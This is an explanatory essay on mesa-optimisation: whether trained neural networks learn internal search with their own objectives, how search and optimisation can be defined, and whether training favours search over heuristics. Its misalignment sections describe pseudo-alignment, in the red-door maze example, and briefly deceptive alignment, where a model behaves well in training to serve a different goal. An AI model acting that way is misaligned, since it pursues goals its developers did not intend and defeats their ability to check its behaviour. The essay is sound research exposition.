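# What algorithms neural networks learn, and when learned search matters for misalignment

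## How a trained network could contain an optimiser

A trained neural network may run an optimisation process of its own, for instance by searching through possible plans for one that scores well against some goal. This is called mesa-optimisation. Developers choose the objective they train a network on, but they do not choose the procedure the trained network follows, and usually they cannot tell what it is. If that procedure includes a search with its own goal, the goal may differ from the one the developers intended. Some accounts of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, presuppose an agent that has learned to search over actions, according to *Understanding Mesa Optimization Using Toy Models*, a post about language-model-style networks that solve mazes. It is unclear how often trained networks contain such a search, partly because researchers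 do not agree on what would count as one.

### Weights, training and the forward pass

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units, loosely modelled on neurons and arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the layer below and sends the result to the layer above. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model, in which early layers may detect edges and later layers may combine them into faces or objects. No one writes these detectors by hand. The numbers that the units produce for a given input are called activations, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and needs one forward pass for each token.

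Training adjusts the weights. The usual method is gradient descent, whose basic step Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write in a form equivalent to

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ).

Here θ stands for all the network's weights and L(θ) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule takes a small step in the opposite direction, with its size set by η. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently.

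Reinforcement learning is a way to train a network when nobody has a correct answer for it to copy. The developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Leading language models typically learn to predict text first, then go through further training that includes reinforcement learning.

Most leading models are transformers, networks with an "attention" mechanism that lets them draw on the most relevant parts of their input. An ordinary transformer uses each layer once per forward pass. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, feeding its internal state back in at every step. This difference matters for search, which repeatedly proposes an option, scores it, and uses the result to decide what to try next. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that a transformer that needed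 the same routine several times in succession would have to learn a separate copy for each use, whereas a recurrent network can reuse one copy.

The contrast is less sharp than it was. Looped transformers run one block of layers several times within a pass, and according to *Looped World Models* (2026), the Ouro language models of 2025 used that design throughout the whole modern training pipeline. An ordinary transformer can also repeat computation by writing out intermediate reasoning, because those tokens go back into its context and shape its later predictions, as *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes.

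### The same move from different procedures

Two chess machines can choose the same move using different algorithms. Suppose one looks up the position in a table of openings and plays the move listed beside it. The other has no table, only a short program that looks ahead. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes how such a program could work. The program lists the legal moves, about thirty in a typical position, and the opponent's replies to each, which makes roughly a thousand combinations. It scores every resulting position, counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for things like weak pawns and freedom of movement. It assumes that the opponent will pick the most damaging reply, so it plays the move whose worst outcome is best. In Shannon's worked example, three moves have worst outcomes of +1, −7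 and −6, so the program plays the first.

These machines may play identically in the opening, since a good table lists the moves that a good search would find. Someone who saw only those moves could not tell the machines apart. If a position is missing from the table, the first machine has no move to play, while the program runs as before. A bigger table would help little, because Shannon put the number of possible positions at roughly 10<sup>43</sup> and dismissed a complete "dictionary" as unfeasible. NicholasKees and janus use a similar contrast, between a book of openings and a much shorter searching program, to explain why training might favour search, though they add that the program takes more computation to run.

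Real networks are harder to classify. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the winning chances after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. To play, a simple outer program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted value. Nobody programmed any further look-ahead. The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. A lookup table cannot explain these results, because only 14.7% of the boards in the main test set, mostly from very early in the game, and 1.33% of those in the puzzles also appeared in the training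 data.

That still does not establish search. The network might compare lines of play internally across its sixteen layers. Or it might use a very large number of heuristics that generalise well, which are rules that map features of a position to an evaluation without comparing alternatives. Ruoss and colleagues also varied the depth of a smaller model while keeping its number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers and 81.3% with sixteen, and they suggest that deeper networks may carry out a longer iterative computation. This is weak evidence for search, because four layers did worse than two, thirty-two did slightly worse than sixteen, and extra layers would also help a network build more elaborate heuristics.

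### The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the vocabulary for this problem. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal structure rather than its results. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser because it runs no search; the person who designed it did the optimising. Shannon's program is an optimiser, with the scoring formula as its objective. The table of openings is not one, however good its moves, and the paper more generally excludes any model that learns a separate output for every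 input.

Gradient descent also fits the definition, since it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. If the resulting network is itself an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is the mesa-objective. They give "mesa" as the Greek opposite of "meta". The term "mesa-optimiser" describes the whole network by the kind of algorithm it runs, and doesn't imply a second agent inside it. They use "learned algorithm" when they want to leave open whether a network searches at all.

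A network can contain a search if its designers build one in. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent with a built-in tree search over its internal representation of the environment. They suggest that a sufficiently expressive network could learn something similar without the built-in part, and they point to experiments in which recurrent networks learned optimisation algorithms. In a chess network, for example, some layers might represent candidate moves, later layers might represent and score the resulting positions, and a final stage might select the move with the highest score. Gradient descent could in principle find such an arrangement, but that doesn't establish that it would.

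The danger arises because nobody writes the mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever internal objective gave good results on the training tasks, and more than one objective may do that. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward. If the mazes are then changed to have blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, an agent whose objective was "reach something red" will reliably go to the wrong objects.

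Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment, meaning that the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past data but not in every situation the agent may meet. It is worse than ordinary error because the agent's skill carries over to the new setting while the intended goal does not. An agent that had only memorised a sequence of turns would run into walls, whereas one that plans well towards the wrong goal can do more harm the better it plans. They compare this to human evolution, though only as an evocative analogy. Selection for genetic fitness produced brains that pursue other ends, so people may, for example, decide not to have children.

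The maze example also shows why a well-chosen training objective would not be enough. The programmers wanted the agent to reach doors and rewarded it for doing so, which achieved *outer alignment*, the match between the base objective and the programmers' intention. But the agent's mesa-objective did not match the base objective, which is a failure of *inner alignment*. In deceptive alignment, an extreme version of this failure, a model with a different goal behaves well in training because doing so serves that goal.

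A network that did no search, and merely steered towards whatever red patch was in view, could also end up at the same red objects. So behaviour that fits a wrong goal is not evidence of a search inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, the behavioural objective, for the goal an observer would infer from behaviour alone, and they allow that even a bottle cap has one in a trivial sense. They concentrate on search because they assume it gives a system enough structure to pursue coherent objectives. They call this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing such objectives.

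### Two gaps

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Three years later NicholasKees and janus, working at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried to turn the idea into something researchers could look for in transformers. They said they were still confused about what kinds of algorithm to expect neural networks to learn, and which kinds should cause concern about misalignment.

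Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding what networks learn to complexity rather than opacity. They are optimistic about an eventual theory but grant that in 2026 the field still has no unified account of why or how trained networks do what they do. Many researchers believe that training favours simple functions. This would matter a good deal for whether networks learn to search, since a short search program might count as simple. But theorists have characterised the bias precisely only in highly specific settings, and they have not settled which measure of simplicity is right.

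The alternative is to study the internal mechanisms behind a finished network's behaviour, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Sometimes this works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might solve such sums with simple carrying, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes current research as limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks.

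Even if researchers could write out the algorithm of any network in full, they would still have to decide which algorithms to worry about. The modular-addition network is plainly harmless because it only adds numbers, and it would be harmless whether or not it used the Fourier method. People wrote Stockfish's search, so its algorithm is already known, and it clearly satisfies the 2019 definition. It is also far stronger than the people it plays. Yet it would be odd to count Stockfish as a misalignment risk, since it only considers chess moves and only scores chess positions. Search alone therefore cannot be the criterion. NicholasKees and janus think the most concerning kind is general-purpose search, which can take on a wide range of problems and simplify them as it runs. They were not sure what the goal of such a search would look like inside a network, or how it would connect to the rest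 of the network.

A later post, *Searching for Searching for Search*, goes further and suggests that looking for search in networks may be too conceptually fraught to be worth pursuing. That seems premature while nobody has spelled out which properties of a search would matter, but the conceptual problem is real and goes back to the original definition. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, and that this, together with the difficulty of interpreting networks, would make it hard to judge whether a given model was a mesa-optimiser. NicholasKees and janus had the same problem with "search", which seemed clear enough for programs that people had written but much less so for anything gradient descent might produce.

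## What counts as search

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* avoids this difficulty by defining optimisation by what a system does, whatever algorithm it uses. It defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls back down if someone pushes it partway up the slope. Billiard balls bouncing round a table do not, because moving one changes where they come to rest.

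Flint's main computational example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by adjusting a guess x with gradient descent to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, later steps bring it back towards 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A negative guess leads to −√2 instead, so the basin has limits, but Flint expects every basin to have them.

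Flint's definition applies to whole systems and does not identify the part that does the optimising. A tree keeps growing after it loses a branch, though no single part of it is the optimiser. Mesa-optimisation, by contrast, is a claim about the computation inside a network. NicholasKees and janus tried to apply Flint's definition to internal computation and had difficulty with image classifiers. A classifier can start from a huge variety of images, many of them noisy, and it narrows each one down, layer by layer, to a single label. This resembles movement from a wide basin to a small target, but it does not seem to be the kind of optimisation that worries people.

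Flint would not count the classifier either, and lists a feed-forward network that identifies faces among AI systems that are not optimising systems. A natural reason is that the classifier cannot recover from disturbances. If someone overwrites the activations in its last layer, it outputs the wrong label, and no later step corrects it. But this answer depends on which disturbances one allows. One commenter on Flint's post argued that almost any program that writes down a result would qualify if the starting points are all the things the memory might have held beforehand. Another objected that a program that finds a minimum in one step, by algebra, is surely optimising, even though nothing gradually approaches a target. So the definition can include nearly every program or exclude an exact solver, depending on how one describes the system. *Defining optimization*, a reference page by the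 research group Dovetail, notes that most definitions count any movement towards an attractor, even in extremely simple systems, whereas people are usually interested in optimisation that is surprising or impressive.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 paper, divides optimisation into two clusters. A selection process can try any option in its search space and get feedback on how good it is, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to adjust its course in flight and cannot go back to try another path. Each adjustment affects both the outcome and the options that remain.

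The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* covers only selection. It excludes thermostats because they never compare alternatives, even though a typical thermostat explicitly represents a target temperature. Demski doubts that the definition should leave out control. Plants work rather like very complex thermostats and have no explicit target that anyone can identify, yet they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments.

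Many systems do both selection and control. A chess program is a controller, because every move in a real game is final, but it selects each move by comparing many possible continuations. Selection can also involve control, because a search has limited computing time and must decide which option to examine next, knowing that time used on poor options cannot be recovered. Demski remained somewhat confused about how to distinguish the two, and suggested that the words might describe two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. On this view, an analysis in terms of selection examines what happens inside the system, and one in terms of control examines how well it performs from the outside. If that is right, researchers can infer almost nothing about a network's algorithm from the label "controller".

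### Many candidates, or any goal

Ivan Vendrov uses "search" in a narrow sense close to Demski's selection: a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best one. The more candidates it evaluates, the more search-like it is. John Wentworth objects in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) that people don't plan this way. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that their calendar is nearly full, looks for a free slot, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be, instead of listing complete trips and scoring them.

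Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Evaluating a plan's consequences shows whether the process works, but the process need not evaluate consequences internally. It also need not solve every possible problem, and the definition excludes other parts of problem-solving, such as gathering information and carrying out the plan.

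Such a process needs heuristics to be efficient, and a heuristic that helps with one problem may be useless for the next. Wentworth answers that there are general methods for producing heuristics. The best understood is problem relaxation, which means ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full problem. The grocery shopper does this by thinking only about time at first.

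If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route from any square to the exit is a straight line, and its length is easy to calculate. A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard path-finding algorithm, can use that length as an estimate of the distance still to go. It scores each square by adding this estimate to the number of steps taken to reach the square, and explores the square with the lowest score first.

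Suppose the exit is four squares east of the start, and the only open squares next to the start are to the east and north. The eastern square scores 1 + 3 = 4 and the northern one scores 1 + √17, or about 5.1, so A* tries east first. That square is a dead end, so A* returns to the northern square and continues east along that row. The scores there rise slowly from 5.1 to 6, and A* finds a six-step route to the exit. It never explores the squares further north, because they all score above 6. The straight-line distance guides the search even though walls block the straight line. And because that distance is never longer than the real route, no shorter route can exist than the one A* finds.

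The same heuristic works for any other exit in the maze. Wentworth thinks heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone short of time can start with the calendar whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

Two comments on the post show how much the definition leaves open. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that it seems to include inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, which computes the answer directly from a formula. Sourbut would reserve "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals in some way. Leon Lang asked whether finding something that satisfies a constraint itself requires going through options, as a computer must when it looks for open shops in a database. Wentworth replied that generating and testing options is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is making it small. This is reasonable, but Wentworth thereby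 concedes that an algorithm may still compare some candidates at that stage.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge borrowed another distinction from statistics, between computing a solution when a problem arrives and applying a mapping learned from earlier solutions. In the notation of Amos (2025), in *On amortized optimization for RL, Bayesian optimization, and biology*, the first of these, direct optimisation, computes

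y\*(x) ∈ argmin<sub>y ∈ Y(x)</sub> f(y; x).

Here x is the problem, such as a maze with a start and an exit. Y(x) is the set of permitted answers, such as the routes that do not pass through walls, and f(y; x) is the quantity to be minimised, such as the length of the route. "argmin" picks out the permitted answers with the lowest value of f. A direct optimiser repeats this minimisation for every new x.

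Amortised optimisation trains a model, usually a neural network, to predict the answer:

ŷ<sub>θ</sub>(x) ≈ y\*(x), with θ chosen to minimise E<sub>x</sub>[L(ŷ<sub>θ</sub>(x), y\*(x))].

As before, θ is the network's weights. L measures how far the prediction is from the true solution, and E<sub>x</sub> is the average over training problems. "Amortise" means to spread an upfront cost over time. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each answer takes a single forward pass. Amos compares the two methods to slow and fast thinking, and says the fast one can be more than 25,000 times faster in variational autoencoders, a type of generative model.

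In the chess transformer described earlier, the network amortises Stockfish's searches, and the outer program adds a little direct optimisation when it picks the move with the highest estimate.

Amortised training does not rule out search inside the network, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs. In these terms, the worry about mesa-optimisation is that training might produce a direct optimiser inside the network if solving a varied set of problems is the best way to predict their solutions.

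### Search without complete plans

Shannon's chess program generates positions and scores each one, so someone inspecting the program would find the positions it considers. A learned search might be much harder to recognise. NicholasKees and janus describe several ways a system could narrow its options without ever representing a complete solution.

A system could compress the search space. The chess concept of a "pin", where a piece cannot safely move because it shields a more valuable one, covers many positions that differ in exactly where the pieces stand, so a system that uses such concepts has far fewer possibilities to consider. The system could also search over constraints. If the opponent makes a serious threat, every good plan must deal with it, so looking for threats rules out many plans before the system has considered any of them. Or it could break the problem into subproblems.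 A* does this in a simple way, since its intermediate results are routes from the start to places along the way. A program looking for a road route from Los Angeles to Seattle works out how to reach Sacramento or Portland instead of comparing thousands of complete journeys.

NicholasKees and janus suggest measuring how much each step narrows the choice, in bits. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so finding a solution among 2<sup>N</sup> candidates takes N bits. A warehouse robot that has to make ten two-way choices on its way to a shelf has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible plans, and settling on one takes 10 bits. A brute-force search would score all 1,024 plans.

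Now suppose that four of the choices make no difference, such as which side of a wide aisle to drive on. Merging the plans that differ only in those choices leaves 64 classes of 16 plans each. That supplies 4 bits, because 1,024 / 64 = 2<sup>4</sup>. The battery must also last the whole trip, and only 8 of the 64 classes satisfy this constraint, which supplies another 3 bits. The robot then compares the remaining 8 classes, and choosing the best supplies the last 3 bits. Any plan in the chosen class will do, so the robot can settle the four unimportant choices as it drives.

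The total is still 10 bits, but only 3 came from comparing candidates. Each of the eight candidates was a partial plan that left four choices open, so an experiment that looked for complete plans in the robot's activations would find none, even if it could read the activations perfectly. Reading them would also be hard in practice, because the more a system compresses a representation, the more it tends to look like noise.

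The sum also doesn't show when the robot did the work. If the robot learned during training that the side of the aisle never matters, the first 4 bits are amortised, and it only has to apply what it learned. If it works this out when it arrives in an unfamiliar warehouse, those 4 bits are part of the search.

Bits are harder to count for a controller. The robot's 1,024 options were given in advance, but a missile flies only one path. Demski points out that we must decide what else the missile might have done before we can say how small a target it hit.

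### Four cases compared

The table applies the definitions to a thermostat, A*, a lookup table and an image classifier. The lookup table lists which way to step from each square of one maze to reach the exit.

| Definition | Thermostat | A* | Lookup table | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search for an explicit objective (2019) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Optimising system | Yes, together with the heater and room | Doubtful alone; yes in a robot that replans | Not alone; yes in a robot that consults it at every step | No |
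| Selection or control | Control | Selection | Control, if it guides a robot | Neither |
| Evaluates many candidates | No | Yes | No | No, unless comparing labels counts |
| General-purpose search | No | Yes, for routes | No | No |
| Direct or amortised | Neither | Direct | Amortised, if it stores earlier solutions | Amortised |

A* is the clearest example of search in the table, but it fits Flint's definition poorly. If someone lowers a stored distance while A* is running, it may return a route that is not the shortest, and unlike the square-root program, it has no tendency to correct the mistake. A robot that uses the lookup table fits the definition well. If someone pushes the robot to another square, it looks up that square and carries on to the exit, so it behaves as an optimising system without comparing anything. Flint's definition measures how well a system recovers from interference,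 which is useful to know but a poor guide to whether the system searches.

The thermostat is hard to classify for a different reason. It resembles a general-purpose search in that it accepts any temperature on its dial as a goal, but this class of goals is very narrow, and the thermostat only decides whether to switch the heating on or off, without returning a plan. It is also neither direct nor amortised, because it doesn't solve a problem afresh or apply a mapping learned from past solutions.

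The classifier's one doubtful entry comes from its last step, which picks the label with the highest score. Matthew Barnett considers the same step in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, using a feed-forward network that moves through a maze towards the nearest key. That network selects only at the end, when it picks the highest-scoring output. Barnett concludes that it is just applying a heuristic. This seems right, because the network has already computed the scores before it compares them, and if that comparison counted as search, almost every classifier would be doing search.

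Wentworth's definition could also include a big enough lookup table. A maze with 100 squares has 9,900 pairs of different start and end points, and a table with a route for every pair would return a plan for any goal within that maze. In practice, the definition excludes such tables because it requires handling a broad range of problems, and a table covering them would soon become too large to store.

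### Which disagreements are verbal

Vendrov and Wentworth's disagreement over the warehouse robot would be mostly about what the word "search" means. In Vendrov's usage, the robot is only slightly search-like because it compares just eight candidates. Wentworth would call it search if the robot could compare candidates for a wide range of goals. The two could agree about every step of its algorithm, and therefore about what it would do in any other warehouse.

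The same goes for much of the argument about where search stops. In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski describes a continuum that starts with brute-force search, followed by search with heuristics, iterative methods such as Newton's, calculus that finds the answer without iteration, decision trees, and lookup tables. Newton's method and calculus find the same minimum of a simple curve, so calling only one of them "search" doesn't help predict the result. Demski proposes not drawing a line, arguing that two equally effective systems are equally concerning whatever their algorithms.

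This is true of systems that are equally effective everywhere, but two systems can be equally effective in training and behave differently afterwards, whatever we call their algorithms. Suppose three robots take the same route through a maze. One runs A* on a map, another uses the lookup table, and the third uses a network trained to imitate the first. If someone adds a wall and updates the map, the A* robot finds a new route, while the robot using the table drives into the wall. If the exit moves, the A* robot needs only the new coordinates, but someone has to rewrite the table. A* can solve a larger maze given more computing time, but extra time doesn't help the robot using the table, because the table has no entries for the new squares.

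The third robot is the difficult case, and the one that resembles a modern AI system. Calling it amortised doesn't let us predict what it will do when the wall appears, because it might have learned something like A*, a set of heuristics that happen to cover the new layout, or neither. Its behaviour depends on which parts of the solution it works out on the spot and which it carries over from training. This can matter even for a robot that plainly does some search, such as the warehouse robot. If that robot learned in training that the side of the aisle never matters, and one side is later blocked, it may still compare the eight classes perfectly, but it can't tell the good plans in a class from the bad ones.

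Selection and control also differ in how they handle disruptions during a task. A system that selects an excellent plan and then follows it without adjusting will fail if someone moves the system halfway through, while a much simpler controller may recover. The ability to take on a new goal is a separate property, and it bears more directly on how dangerous a search might be.

According to Dovetail, the terminology of optimisation has not yet settled, and recent work on language models suggests that "planning" is no more settled than "search". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) separates planning from improvisation using falsifiable criteria, which experiments on a model's activations can test. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses two standards. The weaker one is met when a probe, a small model trained to read information from activations, finds a representation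 compatible with planning. The stricter one requires evidence that the representation affects what the model writes. For a model to count as planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), an internal representation of a later word or concept must cause the model both to produce that word or concept and to write text that leads up to it. These definitions are much easier to test than the older definitions of search. But a model could meet both conditions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* after considering only one word, so it could plan in this sense without comparing alternatives.

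## Whether training favours search over stored heuristics

Even if researchers agreed on a definition of search, they would still not know how often training produces it. The best-known reason to expect training to produce search is the compression argument, which Hubinger and colleagues set out in 2019.

### The compression argument

The argument that training favours search has three premises. First, some tasks require a very complex policy (the full mapping from situations to actions). Second, when several algorithms perform equally well, training tends to select the less complex ones. Third, search is a compact way to produce a complex policy, because the network only has to encode how to find good actions, not the actions themselves. If all three are true, training should tend towards search on hard and varied tasks.

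Chess fits the argument well because it has an enormous number of positions, but one general strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of them. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so there is no complex policy to compress. A classifier trained on random noise needs a complex policy, but the noise has no structure for a compact algorithm to use. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a single maze might learn to solve all mazes. If the maze is long enough, a general path-finding routine has a shorter description than a list of every turn.

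They also give an argument based on variety, which counts optimisation in bits. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Producing a network that does x bits of its own search in each situation uses up f(x) of those bits, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

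(P − f(x))/N + x.

One more bit of search adds a full bit in every kind of situation, while the training bits needed to produce it would otherwise be divided among all N kinds. More search is therefore worthwhile as long as the next bit takes fewer than N bits of training. If every bit of search takes 100 bits of training, search isn't worthwhile with 50 kinds of situation but is with 200. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and note that a network's limited computing power limits how much it can search. They also thought that many models of the time would mostly learn finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them.

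Wentworth added two arguments. The first is that a compact policy requires specific values for fewer weights and leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. If each weight could take only two values, a policy that fixed 20 fewer weights than another would have 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) times as many settings that implement it.

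The other supporting argument concerns subproblems. In the earlier example, finding a road route to Seattle involves finding one to Sacramento. A network can use the same routine for both if its search is retargetable, meaning that changing only the target makes the search pursue a different goal. If Seattle were built into the search, the network would need a second routine for Sacramento.

### Short programs and cheap programs

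In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov objected that an algorithm with a short description may take a lot of computation to run. The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given behaviour. It ignores running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it needs 10!, or roughly 3.6 million, shuffles on average to sort ten different items.

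People like short programs because programmers' time usually costs more than computers' time, but training works within computational limits that the architecture sets in advance. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiply-and-add operations in each and 100 kilobytes of storage for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answers within those limits, and any steps the network uses for search are unavailable for running a better policy. Vendrov concluded that the result might well be a "diffuse bundle of heuristics", and that search was much less likely than people commonly believed.

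Vendrov listed exceptions to the objection. It applies to processes that compare candidates, so training might still favour control, which does not compare them. Some domains, such as randomised mazes, have so few regularities that there are no shortcuts to learn, and in those domains the pressure towards compactness could be enough to make training favour search. Evolution is also a poor guide to gradient descent, because it had to specify the brain through a comparatively small genome, which favours short descriptions, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly.

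Hubinger and colleagues had already made the point about the genome and predicted that penalising running time would make mesa-optimisers less likely. So the two sides agree that pressure for short descriptions favours search and that pressure for fast computation discourages it, but they disagree about which pressure training exerts.

The pressures can conflict, because a task that heuristics can't solve may also need a longer search than the network can run. In an online discussion of the 2019 paper, one commenter proposed a game in which a player adds "A" or "B" to a string each turn and a standard function called SHA-256 scrambles the result. The player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. Heuristics seem useless here, because cryptographers designed SHA-256 to leave no usable pattern. But each scrambling takes at least 64 sequential rounds, so following a single line of play to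 the end takes at least 640, and a network with Vendrov's 50 steps could not search either. Another participant replied that the case for heuristics was about "realistic" tasks, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to define those.

Wentworth replied to Vendrov that efficient search enumerates few options, because general methods such as problem relaxation narrow them down with little computation. This substantially changed the mind of Vendrov, who called it a strong reason to expect something like A\* inside networks despite the extra computation, and added it to the post's caveats. Vendrov accepted the argument from subproblems only for recurrent networks, which can call one routine repeatedly. That excluded the leading transformers of 2022, though looped transformers have since made the exclusion less important.

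Another commenter thought that high capability was evidence of search, since people can build steam engines without generations of evolutionary trial and error. Vendrov attributed human success mainly to culture, and cited AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, as a very capable system that probably doesn't weigh many possibilities before acting. Neither example settles much, because culture explains how people keep a good design but not how someone first arrives at it, and AlphaStar's skill doesn't show what algorithm it uses, any more than strong moves show what algorithm a chess program uses.

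The longest exchange was about the space of possible weights. Vladimir Nesov argued that gradient descent starts from a random point, and so tends to reach behaviours that occupy a lot of that space, which are the simpler ones. Vendrov replied with a counterexample, a model that consists of a single N × N matrix. In general, nothing shorter than the matrix describes what it does. Some matrices behave more simply because they discard information, but a random matrix is almost certain not to be one of them, so starting from a random point creates practically no bias towards them. The counterexample shows that Nesov's argument depends on the architecture, but the argument could still hold for deep networks, where many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour.

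Vendrov's own explanation was that large networks generalise because gradient descent finds weights with a small norm (roughly, weights that are small overall), which is different from finding weights with a short description. Vendrov added that evidence of the two exerting similar pressure would be a crux.

### An example with 100 squares

For example, a network might receive a map of a ten-by-ten grid with walls between some of the squares, plus a start and a goal, and have to output the next move (north, south, east or west). A table of the correct moves for one map takes 19,800 bits, with 2 bits for each of the 9,900 pairs of start and goal. Most of those bits are redundant, because a path-finding program can work out every entry from the map, which takes only 180 bits, one for each place where a wall could separate two squares.

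A simple program of this kind marks the goal, then in each round marks every square that is one open step from a marked one. When the marks reach the start, the program moves to a neighbour marked in the previous round. In an open room this takes at most 18 rounds, the distance between opposite corners. If the walls form a single winding corridor, the ends are 99 steps apart and the program may need 99 rounds.

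The size of a search program inside a network depends on whether the network can repeat a computation. If it takes 10 bits to specify the update of one square, a round of 100 squares takes 1,000 bits. A looped network stores the round only once, so its search program is much smaller than a single table, which takes 19,800 bits. A network without loops needs a separate copy for each of the 99 rounds, which takes 99,000 bits, the size of five tables. In that network, tables are more compact for up to four maps, and search is more compact for six or more. With 1,000 maps, the tables take 19.8 million bits, while the search program still takes 99,000.

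Now suppose the network has room for only 20 rounds of search. In the winding corridor, that is enough for 3,580 of the 9,900 pairs, or about 36%, while a table answers every pair in one step. Tables therefore do better on the corridor as long as the network has room for them, however short the search program is. This is Vendrov's point. But if every map is new, the tables have no entries for it, and even an incomplete search does better than they do.

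| Maps in training | 20 rounds, no loops | 99 rounds, no loops | 99 rounds, with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Table | Table | Search |
| 1,000 | Stored moves, perhaps with short searches | Search | Search |
| A new one each time | Short searches and general heuristics | Search | Search |

The number of rounds also depends on the algorithm. A network could keep track of the shortest known route between every pair of squares and join routes end to end. The longest route it can find would then double with each round, so seven rounds would be enough for a 99-step route. Each round involves checking nearly a million combinations of start, midpoint and goal, well within Vendrov's 100 million operations per step. With 10,000 squares there would be about a trillion combinations, too many for that budget. A fixed budget is therefore a much stronger reason to rule out search on large problems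 than on small ones.

In controlled experiments, whether a transformer memorises or generalises also depends on how many different tasks it trains on. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models training as a trade-off between the loss and complexity of two predictors, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises. The memorising predictor almost always has the lower training loss, but it is more complex. With few tasks, its lower loss eventually outweighs its complexity, so a network that generalised early in training can later switch to memorising. The switch takes far longer with many tasks. This supports the claim that variety favours general solutions, but it doesn't show that the general solution will be a search, since a formula can be general too.

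### Heuristics with fragments of search

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares a network's forward pass to a grandmaster choosing a chess move in one second. The grandmaster has no time to search through a tree of possibilities and has to rely on heuristics. Years of play, including many games with time to search, have shaped those heuristics, so the move approximates the result of a search.

Chess players look ahead when they have more time, but they ignore most branches and skip sequences whose outcome they already know. According to the post, networks will probably learn something similar, a complicated stack of heuristics that borrows parts of various search procedures. The post describes this as more likely than a clean copy of an algorithm such as Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs use to explore many possible continuations.

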